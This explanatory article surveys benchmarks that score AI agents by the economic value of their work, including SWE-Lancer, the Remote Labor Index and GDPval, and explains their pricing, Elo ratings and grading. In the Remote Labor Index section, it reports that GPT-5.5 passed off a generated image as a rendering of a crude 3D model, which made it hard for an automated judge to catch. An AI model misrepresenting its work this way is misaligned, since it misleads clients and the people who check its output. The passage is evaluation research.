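# Benchmarks that score AI agents by the economic value of their work

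## How AI agents came to be scored by the value of work

An economic-value benchmark is a standard test of AI systems, with tasks chosen, weighted or reported by price, wage, occupation or profit. Some use freelance coding jobs with known fees. Others use legal briefs, nursing care plans, the accounts of an investment fund or a simulated vending machine that the AI has to run. These benchmarks have multiplied since 2024, as interest grew in how much paid work AI could take over. Their results are often given in dollars or as a comparison with a professional, which makes them easy to quote, but readers can easily misread them because "economic value" has at least four meanings in this literature.

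### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI models. Most economic-value benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model reads the task and the record of its earlier steps, calls a tool, reads the result and calls the next one. The software that runs this loop and lets the model read files and take actions is called the harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of model and the choice of harness as separate decisions. Strictly, a score applies to the combination of the two. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs them all in its own harness, Stirrup, to keep the harness constant.

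An agent's deliverable is the finished work it hands in, such as a spreadsheet, a memo or a code change. One way to grade it is with a rubric, a list of criteria that the work must meet. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new client's first fund reports, due out that day, which are graded on 20 criteria. The agent must notice that someone entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, which overstates the holding by about $25.7 million. It must also advise holding the reports back, and it must not raise a false alarm about another share whose price is correct. An agent that meets 19 criteria scores 95% under partial credit and zero under a full-pass rule. Because the criteria carry equal weight, the partial-credit score is the same whether the missed criterion concerns a detail or the $25.7 million error.

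The other way is to compare two deliverables side by side. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals ranked unlabelled work by models and by people in the same occupation. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's deliverable, and it can change a great deal depending on how ties are counted. Suppose graders prefer the model in 30 of 100 comparisons and the human in 50, and call the other 20 ties. The win rate is 30% if ties don't count as wins, 50% if they do, and 40% if each counts as half a win.

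An Elo rating, a method that comes from chess, turns many such comparisons into one number per model. *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a study of the method's use on language models, gives the standard formula for the expected score of a model with rating A against a model with rating B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

For a model at 1,700 against one at 1,600, that is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / (1 + 0.56) = 0.64.

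The stronger model should therefore score about 64% of the points, with a win worth one and a tie worth a half. Models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point gap gives the stronger model odds of ten to one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets out the chess procedure, in which each result changes a rating by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets the step size. If K is 4, the stronger model gains 1.44 points for a win and loses 2.56 for a defeat. For its version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis instead fits all the ratings at once, choosing the set that makes the observed results most likely.

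Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. Each benchmark's maker therefore gives one entrant a fixed rating to set the scale. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from freelance projects, fixes the human freelancers' work at 1,000. Artificial Analysis fixes one setting of the model GPT-5.5 at 1,000 on AA-Briefcase, a test of simulated business projects. A rating of 1,100 means better than the paid freelancers on the first test, but only better than that setting of GPT-5.5 on the second.

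### Four things called economic value

The simplest meaning of economic value is the price a client paid for the work. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses over 1,400 software tasks from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with real payouts from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. A model that completes the bug fix gets credit for $50.

If no client paid for the task itself, a benchmark's makers can estimate a price. Patwardhan and colleagues multiply the time that experts think a task takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. A seven-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $50 an hour would be worth $350. If the experts doubled their time estimate, the value would double even though the work was the same. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office tasks, practitioners who had outsourced similar work online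 priced about a fifth of the tasks. For the rest, three experts estimated a price from the occupation, the complexity of the task and typical pay.

Many tests put no dollar figure on their tasks, which are considered economically valuable because they belong to a high-earning occupation or sector. For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for job categories with many workers and high salaries, and software development was one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) maps its 108 computer-use tasks onto official occupation groups. This is the weakest of the four senses, because a routine chore in a lucrative profession can count for as much as the work that justifies the salary.

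Other benchmarks score an agent by the profit it earns. Backlund and Petersson give an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run, then score it by its final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Later tests apply the same idea to online shops and a supermarket, according to the survey of earlier work in *AutoVend* (2026). *EcoGym* (2026) includes a freelance market in which a second language model inspects the agent's work and sets the payment. No real customers pay in these simulations, so the profit depends on how the designers modelled demand.

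None of the four is the gain an employer would see. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between the cost of running the agent, the potential value of the work, and the return on deployment after paying for human oversight. If a professional spends five hours checking and repairing an agent's work on a $350 task, paying for that time uses up most of the $350.

### Why exams and coding tests lost favour

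*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, describes a progression that begins with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects. Next came applied tests such as SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software projects, then SWE-Lancer, which added market prices, and then GDPval, which extended the approach from software to 44 occupations. OpenAI credited academic exams and coding competitions with advancing model reasoning, but judged that they often fall short of the tasks people handle in everyday work.

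Part of the problem was saturation. Once the leading models all score near the top of a test, their scores no longer distinguish them or show progress. Most models did poorly on MMLU when it appeared in 2020. By late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were close to acing it, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Mazeika and colleagues also say that knowledge tests at the limits of human skill are becoming saturated.

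In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench problems, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Gains had slowed, and engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The leading models that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, because the problems come from public code that developers use to train models. OpenAI pointed to GDPval, whose tasks experts write privately, as a better approach. The audit came five months after GDPval, so it supports the change of direction but did not cause it.

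The second complaint was that the older tests had little to do with jobs. Xu and colleagues objected that some designers of agent benchmarks had drawn tasks from their own team's browsing history, which favoured what matters to computer scientists. Nobody had asked how important the tasks were or how much time they took. They considered SWE-bench relevant to real work, but only to a narrow part of it.

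Patwardhan and colleagues also argue that directly testing what models can do might give an earlier reading than adoption rates and growth figures, which reflect a technology's effects late. Electricity and computers, for example, took decades to spread through the economy. A win rate against a fixed human baseline stops at 100%, although they present the win rate as a measure with no upper limit. They propose replacing the human's work with that of ever stronger models, but the score would then no longer compare models with a professional.

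Exams and coding tests remained in use. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended moving to another coding test, SWE-bench Pro. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis's composite index gave equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, at a quarter each.

### OpenAI's charter and the profit definition

Before these tests existed, OpenAI's April 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance at work rather than on reasoning, consciousness or exam results. A test that compares models with professionals in high-earning occupations comes close to measuring whether they outperform humans at economically valuable work. It leaves largely open whether they are "highly autonomous" and whether they outperform humans at "most" such work, particularly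 when the model receives a complete brief and has a single attempt.

The extent of the charter's influence on the benchmarks is harder to establish. OpenAI opened the GDPval announcement with its AGI mission, but it based the name and the choice of occupations on gross domestic product and did not present the score as a test for AGI. Researchers outside OpenAI, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, built TheAgentCompany. They started from the dispute over whether AI would automate most human labour within a few years or affect only a small part of the labour market. The shared wording makes some influence from the charter likely, at least on OpenAI's own tests.

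The definition of AGI also mattered to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a more precise definition than the charter's. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that they had agreed on one in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the key passage, which says OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

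The agreement's condition for AGI concerned the ability to generate $100 billion in profit, not having already earned it. In the summary in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this threshold was an addition to charter-like wording about outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. The popular version, that the companies define AGI as $100 billion in profit, leaves out both details. The agreement itself was undisclosed, so the figure rests on The Information's account of documents that OpenAI had given to investors. That account is decent evidence for the threshold but not enough to settle the exact wording.

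The arrangement did not last. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition was unchanged. On 27 April 2026 new terms made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technological progress, which Willison took as the end of the clause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles the same month, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that they give AGI less prominence than the charter had. The contract and the benchmarks both measure AI in money, but no benchmark scores a model by returns to its developer's investors. The profit in Vending-Bench belongs to the agent's simulated business.

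### From TheAgentCompany to November 2026

TheAgentCompany, from December 2024, used labour statistics to choose what kind of workplace to simulate. Xu and colleagues began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They estimated the total value of each job category by multiplying its number of workers by the median salary. General managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers ranked high. The researchers excluded nursing and similar categories because they involve physical work, and chose to simulate a software company, where agents could also be given tasks in finance, administration and project management.

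The agent works through 175 tasks with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can use the company's internal sites for code, documents, project tracking and chat, and can message simulated colleagues played by a language model. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and programs verify most of the checkpoints. The partial score is half the share of points earned, plus another 0.5 if the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent with 8 of 10 points gets 0.4, and one with all 10 gets 1.

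Xu and colleagues used wages only to choose the setting. They drew the tasks from O*NET lists, their own experience and brainstorming with language models, and assigned points according to each checkpoint's importance within its task. They caution against inferring from the results that any whole job faces automation.

Later benchmark makers either priced the work or sampled professions. The data company Mercor sampled four professional jobs in *The AI Productivity Index*, known as APEX (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), followed by a version for agents, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Artificial Analysis now runs adaptations of several such tests, including AutomationBench from the software company Zapier and GDP.pdf from Surge AI, the data company behind DAYJOB. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reuses the 220 public GDPval tasks but compares models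 with one another rather than with a human professional.

| Date | Test | Maker | Unit of value | Grading method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | TheAgentCompany | Xu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon and others | Job categories with high headcount and pay | Checkpoints, mostly verified by programs; full and partial scores |
| Feb 2025 | SWE-Lancer | Miserendino and colleagues, OpenAI | Price paid on Upwork | Software tests; match with the original manager's choice |
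| Feb 2025 | Vending-Bench | Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs | Simulated profit | Net worth at the end of the run |
| Sept 2025 | APEX | Bencheck and colleagues, Mercor | Four professional jobs | Expert-written rubrics |
| Sept 2025 | GDPval | Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI | High-earning occupations; hours × median wage | Blind comparison with a professional's work, by experts |
| Oct 2025 | Remote Labor Index | Mazeika and colleagues, Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Project cost reported by the freelancer | Human judgement against the freelancer's deliverable; Elo between agents |
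| Jan 2026 | APEX-Agents | Vidgen and colleagues, Mercor | Banking, consulting and law | Rubrics, applied by a language model |
| Apr 2026 | AutomationBench | Zapier | Business functions such as finance and sales | Program checks on the final state of simulated apps |
| July 2026 | GDP.pdf | Surge AI | Ten professional domains | Rubrics; full pass in Artificial Analysis's version |
| Oct 2026 | DAYJOB | Finley and colleagues, Surge AI | Healthcare and finance work | Rubrics, applied by an AI agent; full pass |
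| Nov 2026 (version in use) | GDPval-AA v2.1 | Artificial Analysis | GDPval's occupations | Comparison between models by three AI judges; Elo |
| Nov 2026 (version in use) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | Multi-week business projects | Rubrics and comparisons by AI judges, combined into Elo |

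## Tasks with a market price: SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index

SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index both take their dollar values from freelance work, most of which clients had already bought. SWE-Lancer covers only software and needs no human graders. The Remote Labor Index covers design, video, audio, architecture and other computer-based work, and human graders compare every result with a freelancer's. Both report how much an agent would have earned, which can differ widely from the share of tasks it completes.

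### SWE-Lancer

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. The payouts for its roughly 1,400 jobs total $1 million. One job, a $32,000 feature, makes up 3.2% of that, as much as 640 bug fixes at $50 each.

SWE-Lancer has two kinds of task. In a coding task, the model writes a software change, and end-to-end tests check it by running the application much as a user would, rather than examining one function at a time. Miserendino and colleagues had these tests verified three times by experienced engineers. In a managerial task, the model picks one of the competing proposals and gets credit if its choice matches that of the engineering manager originally hired for the job.

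Luck affects scores more in the managerial tasks than in the coding tasks. A faulty code change seldom passes a thorough test by chance, but a model picking at random among four proposals would match the manager's choice a quarter of the time. The manager may also have chosen badly, in which case a model that picks a better proposal earns nothing. The $1 million total covers both kinds of task.

The first results are now out of date. McKay reports in *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, just over $400,000, or a little over 40% of the money available. OpenAI's GPT-4o earned less. Models had a lower success rate on the coding tasks than on the test as a whole, as one would expect if choosing a solution is easier than writing one.

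In July 2025 OpenAI changed the SWE-Lancer dataset so that the tasks no longer need an internet connection, which had been a main cause of variation in the results. It published the updated results in its system cards, which report its models' capability and safety tests. Because the test changed, better models may not account for all of the difference between a February 2025 score and a later one. OpenAI also released part of the test to the public as SWE-Lancer Diamond, with tasks worth $500,800 in total. Earning $300,000 would be 30% of the original full set but 60% of Diamond, so a dollar figure is hard to interpret unless the developer names the set.

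### How dollar weighting changes a score

The share of money earned is:

share of money earned = sum(value × solved) / sum(value)

Here "value" is the price of a task, and "solved" is 1 if the model completed it and 0 if not. Suppose a test has nine bug fixes at $500 each and one feature at $15,500, for a total of $20,000. A model that solves only the bug fixes has a pass rate of 90% but earns $4,500, or 22.5% of the money. A model that solves only the feature has a pass rate of 10% but earns 77.5% of the money.

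The two scores are linked by an identity:

share of money earned = pass rate + covariance(value, solved) / average value

The covariance is negative when a model does better on cheap tasks and positive when it does better on expensive ones. In the first case above, the average value is $2,000 and the covariance is −$1,350, so the share is 0.90 − 0.675 = 0.225. If success were unrelated to price, the covariance would be zero and the two scores would be equal. When a developer publishes both scores, readers can compare them to see whether the model succeeds mainly on cheap or expensive tasks.

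Dollar weighting makes sense for estimating how much paid work a model could take over, since a client who pays $15,500 for a feature and $500 for a fix values the feature more. But a few expensive tasks can decide the result. In the example, success or failure on the feature alone moves the score by 77.5 percentage points.

### Building the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, each with a written brief, the input files and the finished work of a human professional.

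Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that did not suit a standard test. They excluded categories that involve physical labour, teamwork or conversations with the client, as well as work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that graders could not open in a web browser. They also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have provided little information. That choice makes the test harder than the freelance market it comes from. However, they did not treat a model's success on an individual project in another category as a reason to remove it.

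They then advertised on Upwork in each remaining category and hired 358 freelancers to supply samples of past work. On average, these freelancers had worked 2,341 hours on the platform and earned $23,364. They submitted 550 projects, and the researchers paid between $15 and $200 for each. The researchers also added 33 pieces of digital work they had found online, with the creators' permission. After checking that each brief was complete and replacing clients' names and logos, they kept 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's categories. They published ten and kept the other 230 private so that developers could not train models on them.

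The resulting set of projects leans heavily towards pictures, sound and 3D models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, attributes this to the rule that graders must be able to inspect the work by looking at or listening to it. One of the public projects asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments, which took 30 hours. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects were very large, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

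Mazeika and colleagues report a mean project cost of $632.60 and a total of $143,991. Both figures almost certainly cover only the projects with a known price, although the researchers do not say so outright. They know the cost of 95% of the 240 projects, or about 228, and leave the others out of any calculation that needs a cost. Multiplying $632.60 by 228 gives $144,233, within 0.2% of the stated total, while multiplying it by 240 gives $151,824. About a dozen projects therefore count towards the share that an agent completes but cannot add to the money it earns.

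### Grading by a reasonable client's standard

Three graders assess each deliverable, and the majority decides. They read the brief, then examine the freelancer's work and then the agent's. Each grader judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's deliverable as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. If it does, they also record whether it is better.

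Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but switched to an overall judgement after finding that a design could meet every listed criterion and still look unprofessional. Graders hold the agent to the freelancer's standard, so the agent's version may have a small flaw if the freelancer's has a similar one. They can stop as soon as they find a fault that makes the work unusable. At launch, graders took 11.4 minutes on average and were asked to take no more than 20.

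The people who commissioned the projects did not grade the work, so the "reasonable client" is hypothetical. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how graders imagine being a customer with money at stake, or how they avoid judging by superficial features.

Graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every deliverable fails, as was the case at launch. Two people who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how reliably graders judge good work. Other checks are more reassuring. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that graders had accepted. Two researchers also graded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case in which graders had wrongly rejected an agent's work, though with a sample of that size, the true rate of wrongful rejection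 could still be as high as 5.8%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex, so these checks need repeating now that agents succeed far more often.

Replacing the human graders with a model has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 report, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, describes an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client might. Its makers adjusted it until it matched the human graders on four earlier agents, whose combined success rate was 3.3%. On two newer models, it was too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.25% for the human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it might still be useful for comparing them.

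One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not rendered from it. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and today's AI models are still weak at operating that kind of software.

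### Four metrics and what they showed at launch

The main metric is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which graders judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

At launch the automation rates were too low to distinguish the agents well, so Mazeika and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings from direct comparisons. Graders looked at two agents' attempts and chose the one closer to a finished project, considering overall quality only if both had succeeded. An agent could therefore raise its rating with a better attempt even if no client would accept the work. With human work fixed at 1,000, ratings ran from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, an agent product. Graders agreed less often on these comparisons, 56.9% of the time against 33% by chance, but in most disagreements one grader had called a tie, and they favoured opposite agents in only 5.9%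 of cases.

A third metric, dollars earned, adds up the human prices of the projects an agent completed. The table gives the launch results, with project counts calculated from the automation rates. For example, 2.5% of 240 projects is six.

| Agent at launch | Automation rate | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
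| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5, command line | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, computer use | 0.8% | 2 | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 0.1% |

Working through a command line, GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. When it operated a computer through the screen, it completed two projects and earned exactly as much as Grok 4 did with five. With so few successes, one well-paid project can reverse two agents' ranking. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have had an automation rate of 0.4% and earned 13 times as much as Manus.

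Every agent also earned a smaller share of the money than its share of the projects. This is only weak evidence that agents could manage only the cheap work, because half of the priced projects cost $200 or less and a few expensive ones account for much of the total. A handful of successes picked at random would therefore usually earn less than their proportional share.

The last metric, which the researchers call autoflation, measures how far agents reduce the cost of having all the projects done:

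autoflation = 1 − sum(lowest cost of an acceptable result) / sum(human cost)

Suppose freelancers charged $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an agent completes only the $200 project, at a cost of $5. The whole set then costs $805 instead of $1,000, so autoflation, the percentage reduction in total cost, is 19.5%. Scale Labs' online leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead describes a metric called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. In the same example the savings are zero, 97.5% and zero, for an average of 32.5%, so the two metrics are not interchangeable.

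Autoflation also assumes that the client knows in advance which agent will succeed at which project, because the formula uses the cheapest successful agent for each project and ignores what the failed attempts cost. Those attempts were cheap to generate at launch, when a deliverable cost $2.34 on average, but checking them was slow. At 11.4 minutes each, one person would need about 46 hours to check an agent's 240 deliverables, and at launch would have found at most six good ones.

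Many of the failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues analyzed roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some deliverables had several faults. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data collection. Manus, for example, produced two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook.

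### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Progress was slow at first. In February 2026 the best score was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though The Decoder gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects (99 of 240), according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

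Better models explain only part of this, because the conditions also changed. The original computer-use set-up had a default time limit of one hour and a spending limit of $30 per project. Brand and Burnham suspected the early results understated what the models could do. Photoshop and other standard programs do not run on Linux, which the agents used. Agents working through the command line relied on a separate video generator, so their videos had its faults, such as garbled lettering.

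By July 2026, agents could spend up to 24 hours on each project, using a computer with more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center says this improved results, but it has not reported how much of the rise came from each change.

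Better models probably still account for much of the improvement. Brand and Burnham learned from the test's makers that agents already had longer time limits and additional software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%, so the extra time and tools were not enough for that model. In both the July and November tests, agents had up to 24 hours and a budget for each project. If the set-up was otherwise similar, the jump from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months came mostly from better models.

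The Center for AI Safety says that the best score doubles every three months. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, which is about four doublings and consistent with that rate. As Welingelichte Kringen notes, a percentage cannot exceed 100, so the score can double only once more from 41.3%.

The score also covers only a selected set of self-contained projects, so it is not a forecast about employment. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) uses the result to argue that automation is moving faster than society can adapt, but warns that it does not mean AI will remove 41.3% of the world's jobs. Agents are still strongest at audio, images, reports and data collection. They have the most trouble with projects whose files must all fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side.

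### What a price shows

Each price in these tests is what one client paid one freelancer, in one market and at one time. It shows that somebody wanted the work enough to pay for it, which is not true of an exam question. With a price, researchers also don't need to estimate the work's value from hours and wages, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for GDPval.

Some of the prices in the Remote Labor Index are approximate. Freelancers reported them from records or memory, and when they gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. Others are a professional's estimate of a fair price for redoing the work from scratch, which no client agreed to. Most of the projects had a paying client, so the total is probably about right, though individual prices may be inaccurate.

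The benchmark's prices are fixed, so they also go out of date. Where the completion date is known, most of the projects are from the five years before the benchmark appeared, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. They conclude that their figures probably understate what the work would cost now. AI could also raise or lower prices. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

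The choice of market matters even more. Dividing the mean price of a project in the Remote Labor Index by the mean time gives about $22 an hour. Brand and Burnham observe that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than an average project in the index. A benchmark built from law firms' invoices would therefore total far more dollars for the same amount of human work. The same files can also have more than one price. Clients paid hundreds of dollars for a typical large project made to order, and the researchers then paid freelancers $41 on average for permission to reuse samples of such work.

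A task's price is also not the same as its benefit to the buyer. A client who pays $500 for a repair to an online shop presumably expects to gain at least $500 from it, but might expect to gain $50,000. The price also leaves out effects on other people. Weighting tasks by price would count a $5,000 advertisement a hundred times as heavily as a $50 bug fix, even if the advertisement sold people something harmful and the fix protected thousands of people's personal data.

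Price is also probably a poor guide to how difficult a project is for agents. In the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer generally cost more, with a correlation of 0.785 between price and working time on logarithmic scales. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as human working time rose, and may even have risen slightly. Models still fail at some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they complete in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. This evidence is indirect because it uses working time in place of price, so comparing price with success directly would be a better test.

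Finally, nobody paid the models. The clients already had their software, logos and floor plans, and the $400,000 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "earned" is the total once paid to people for the same tasks. Treating it as potential income assumes that clients would pay a model as much as they paid a person. They would have little reason to if anyone could get the same result for a few dollars. Competition would push the price towards the cost of running the model, and clients would keep most of the money. Autoflation relies on optimistic assumptions, but it comes closer to describing that outcome than dollars earned.

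## Expert comparison across occupations: GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval, released in September 2025, from wage statistics instead of freelance prices because salaried nurses and accountants do not charge separately for each care plan or spreadsheet. Professionals wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupations compared models' deliverables with the human originals. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable wins or ties, so it measures expert judgments of quality rather than dollar value.

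### Choosing the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues first selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Together, these sectors produced about 76% of GDP. The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers, so general managers, for example, were placed in retail.

In each sector, GDPval then looked for the five predominantly digital occupations with the largest wage bills (the total pay of everyone in the occupation). GPT-4o labeled each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total task weight. Each task's weight was the average of its frequency, importance and relevance ratings, taken as fractions of the maximum. For example, a task rated 3.5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for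 importance and 90 out of 100 for relevance would have a weight of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.73.

This rule let in some jobs that few people would call desk work, such as registered nursing, which TheAgentCompany had left out because it is physical. GDPval tests only the digital part of such jobs, so a high score in nursing would reflect work on documents such as care plans and would be weak evidence of skill at bedside care. The list has 44 occupations rather than 45 because retail has only four.

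| Sector | Share of US GDP | Annual wages of the chosen occupations | Share of GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | $62 billion | 11.4% |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 11.4% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 11.4% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 11.4% |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | 11.4% |
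| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 11.4% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | 9.1% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | 11.4% |
| Information | 5.4% | about $35 billion | 11.4% |

GDPval uses wages to select occupations but not to weight them. General and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year, about 16% of all wages in the set, while concierges together earn $1.8 billion. Each occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so each makes up 2.3% of the test. Weighting the score by wages would better reflect the amount of paid work each occupation represents. It would also make the score depend heavily on a few tasks, since the five public tasks for general managers would account for 16% of it.

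The name GDPval can also suggest that the test covers more of the economy than it does. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP in 2024, and the tasks sample only part of each job. The public tasks correspond to 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for these occupations, or 14%. They involve a larger share of O*NET's broad categories of work activity, 26 of 41.

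### Writing and pricing the tasks

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about one applicant in ten and paid at least $40 an hour. Each writer drew on their own past work to produce a request, any reference files needed and a finished deliverable. An industrial engineer who took part described redesign tasks that included detailed drawings and precise measurements and required a new layout with shorter walking distances.

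At least three people, and five on average, reviewed each task. Among other things, they checked that someone else in the occupation could complete it from the information given. OpenAI's models also flagged possible faults, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes, but the experts made the decisions.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for five tasks per occupation. All the main results come from these 220 tasks, known as the gold subset.

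Each task's value is its estimated hours multiplied by the median wage. In the gold subset, values range from $12.59 to $4,114, with a mean of $398 and a median of $175. The mean is more than double the median because a few tasks are very long. The median task takes 5 hours and the longest takes 100. In the full set, the longest task takes 605 hours and the most valuable is worth $32,029.

These values are probably too low, because Patwardhan and colleagues applied median wages to unusually experienced professionals. The values also do not affect the win rate, which counts a loss on the $12.59 task as much as a loss on the $4,114 task. In SWE-Lancer, by contrast, the expensive jobs dominate the total.

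### Blind comparison by experts

A grader from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task and had three graders assess each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so at $40 an hour, grading one model would cost at least $79,000 if graders made every comparison separately.

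According to OpenAI, the person who wrote each task also produced the human deliverable. This probably favoured the human side, because the writer knew exactly what the request was meant to produce. Another professional working from the same request might have done worse. The score therefore compares a model with each task's experienced writer, a higher standard than the average worker in the occupation.

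The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised these habits could have guessed which deliverable came from a model.

To measure how far graders agreed, the researchers recorded a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, then calculated:

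agreement = 1 − |first grade − second grade|

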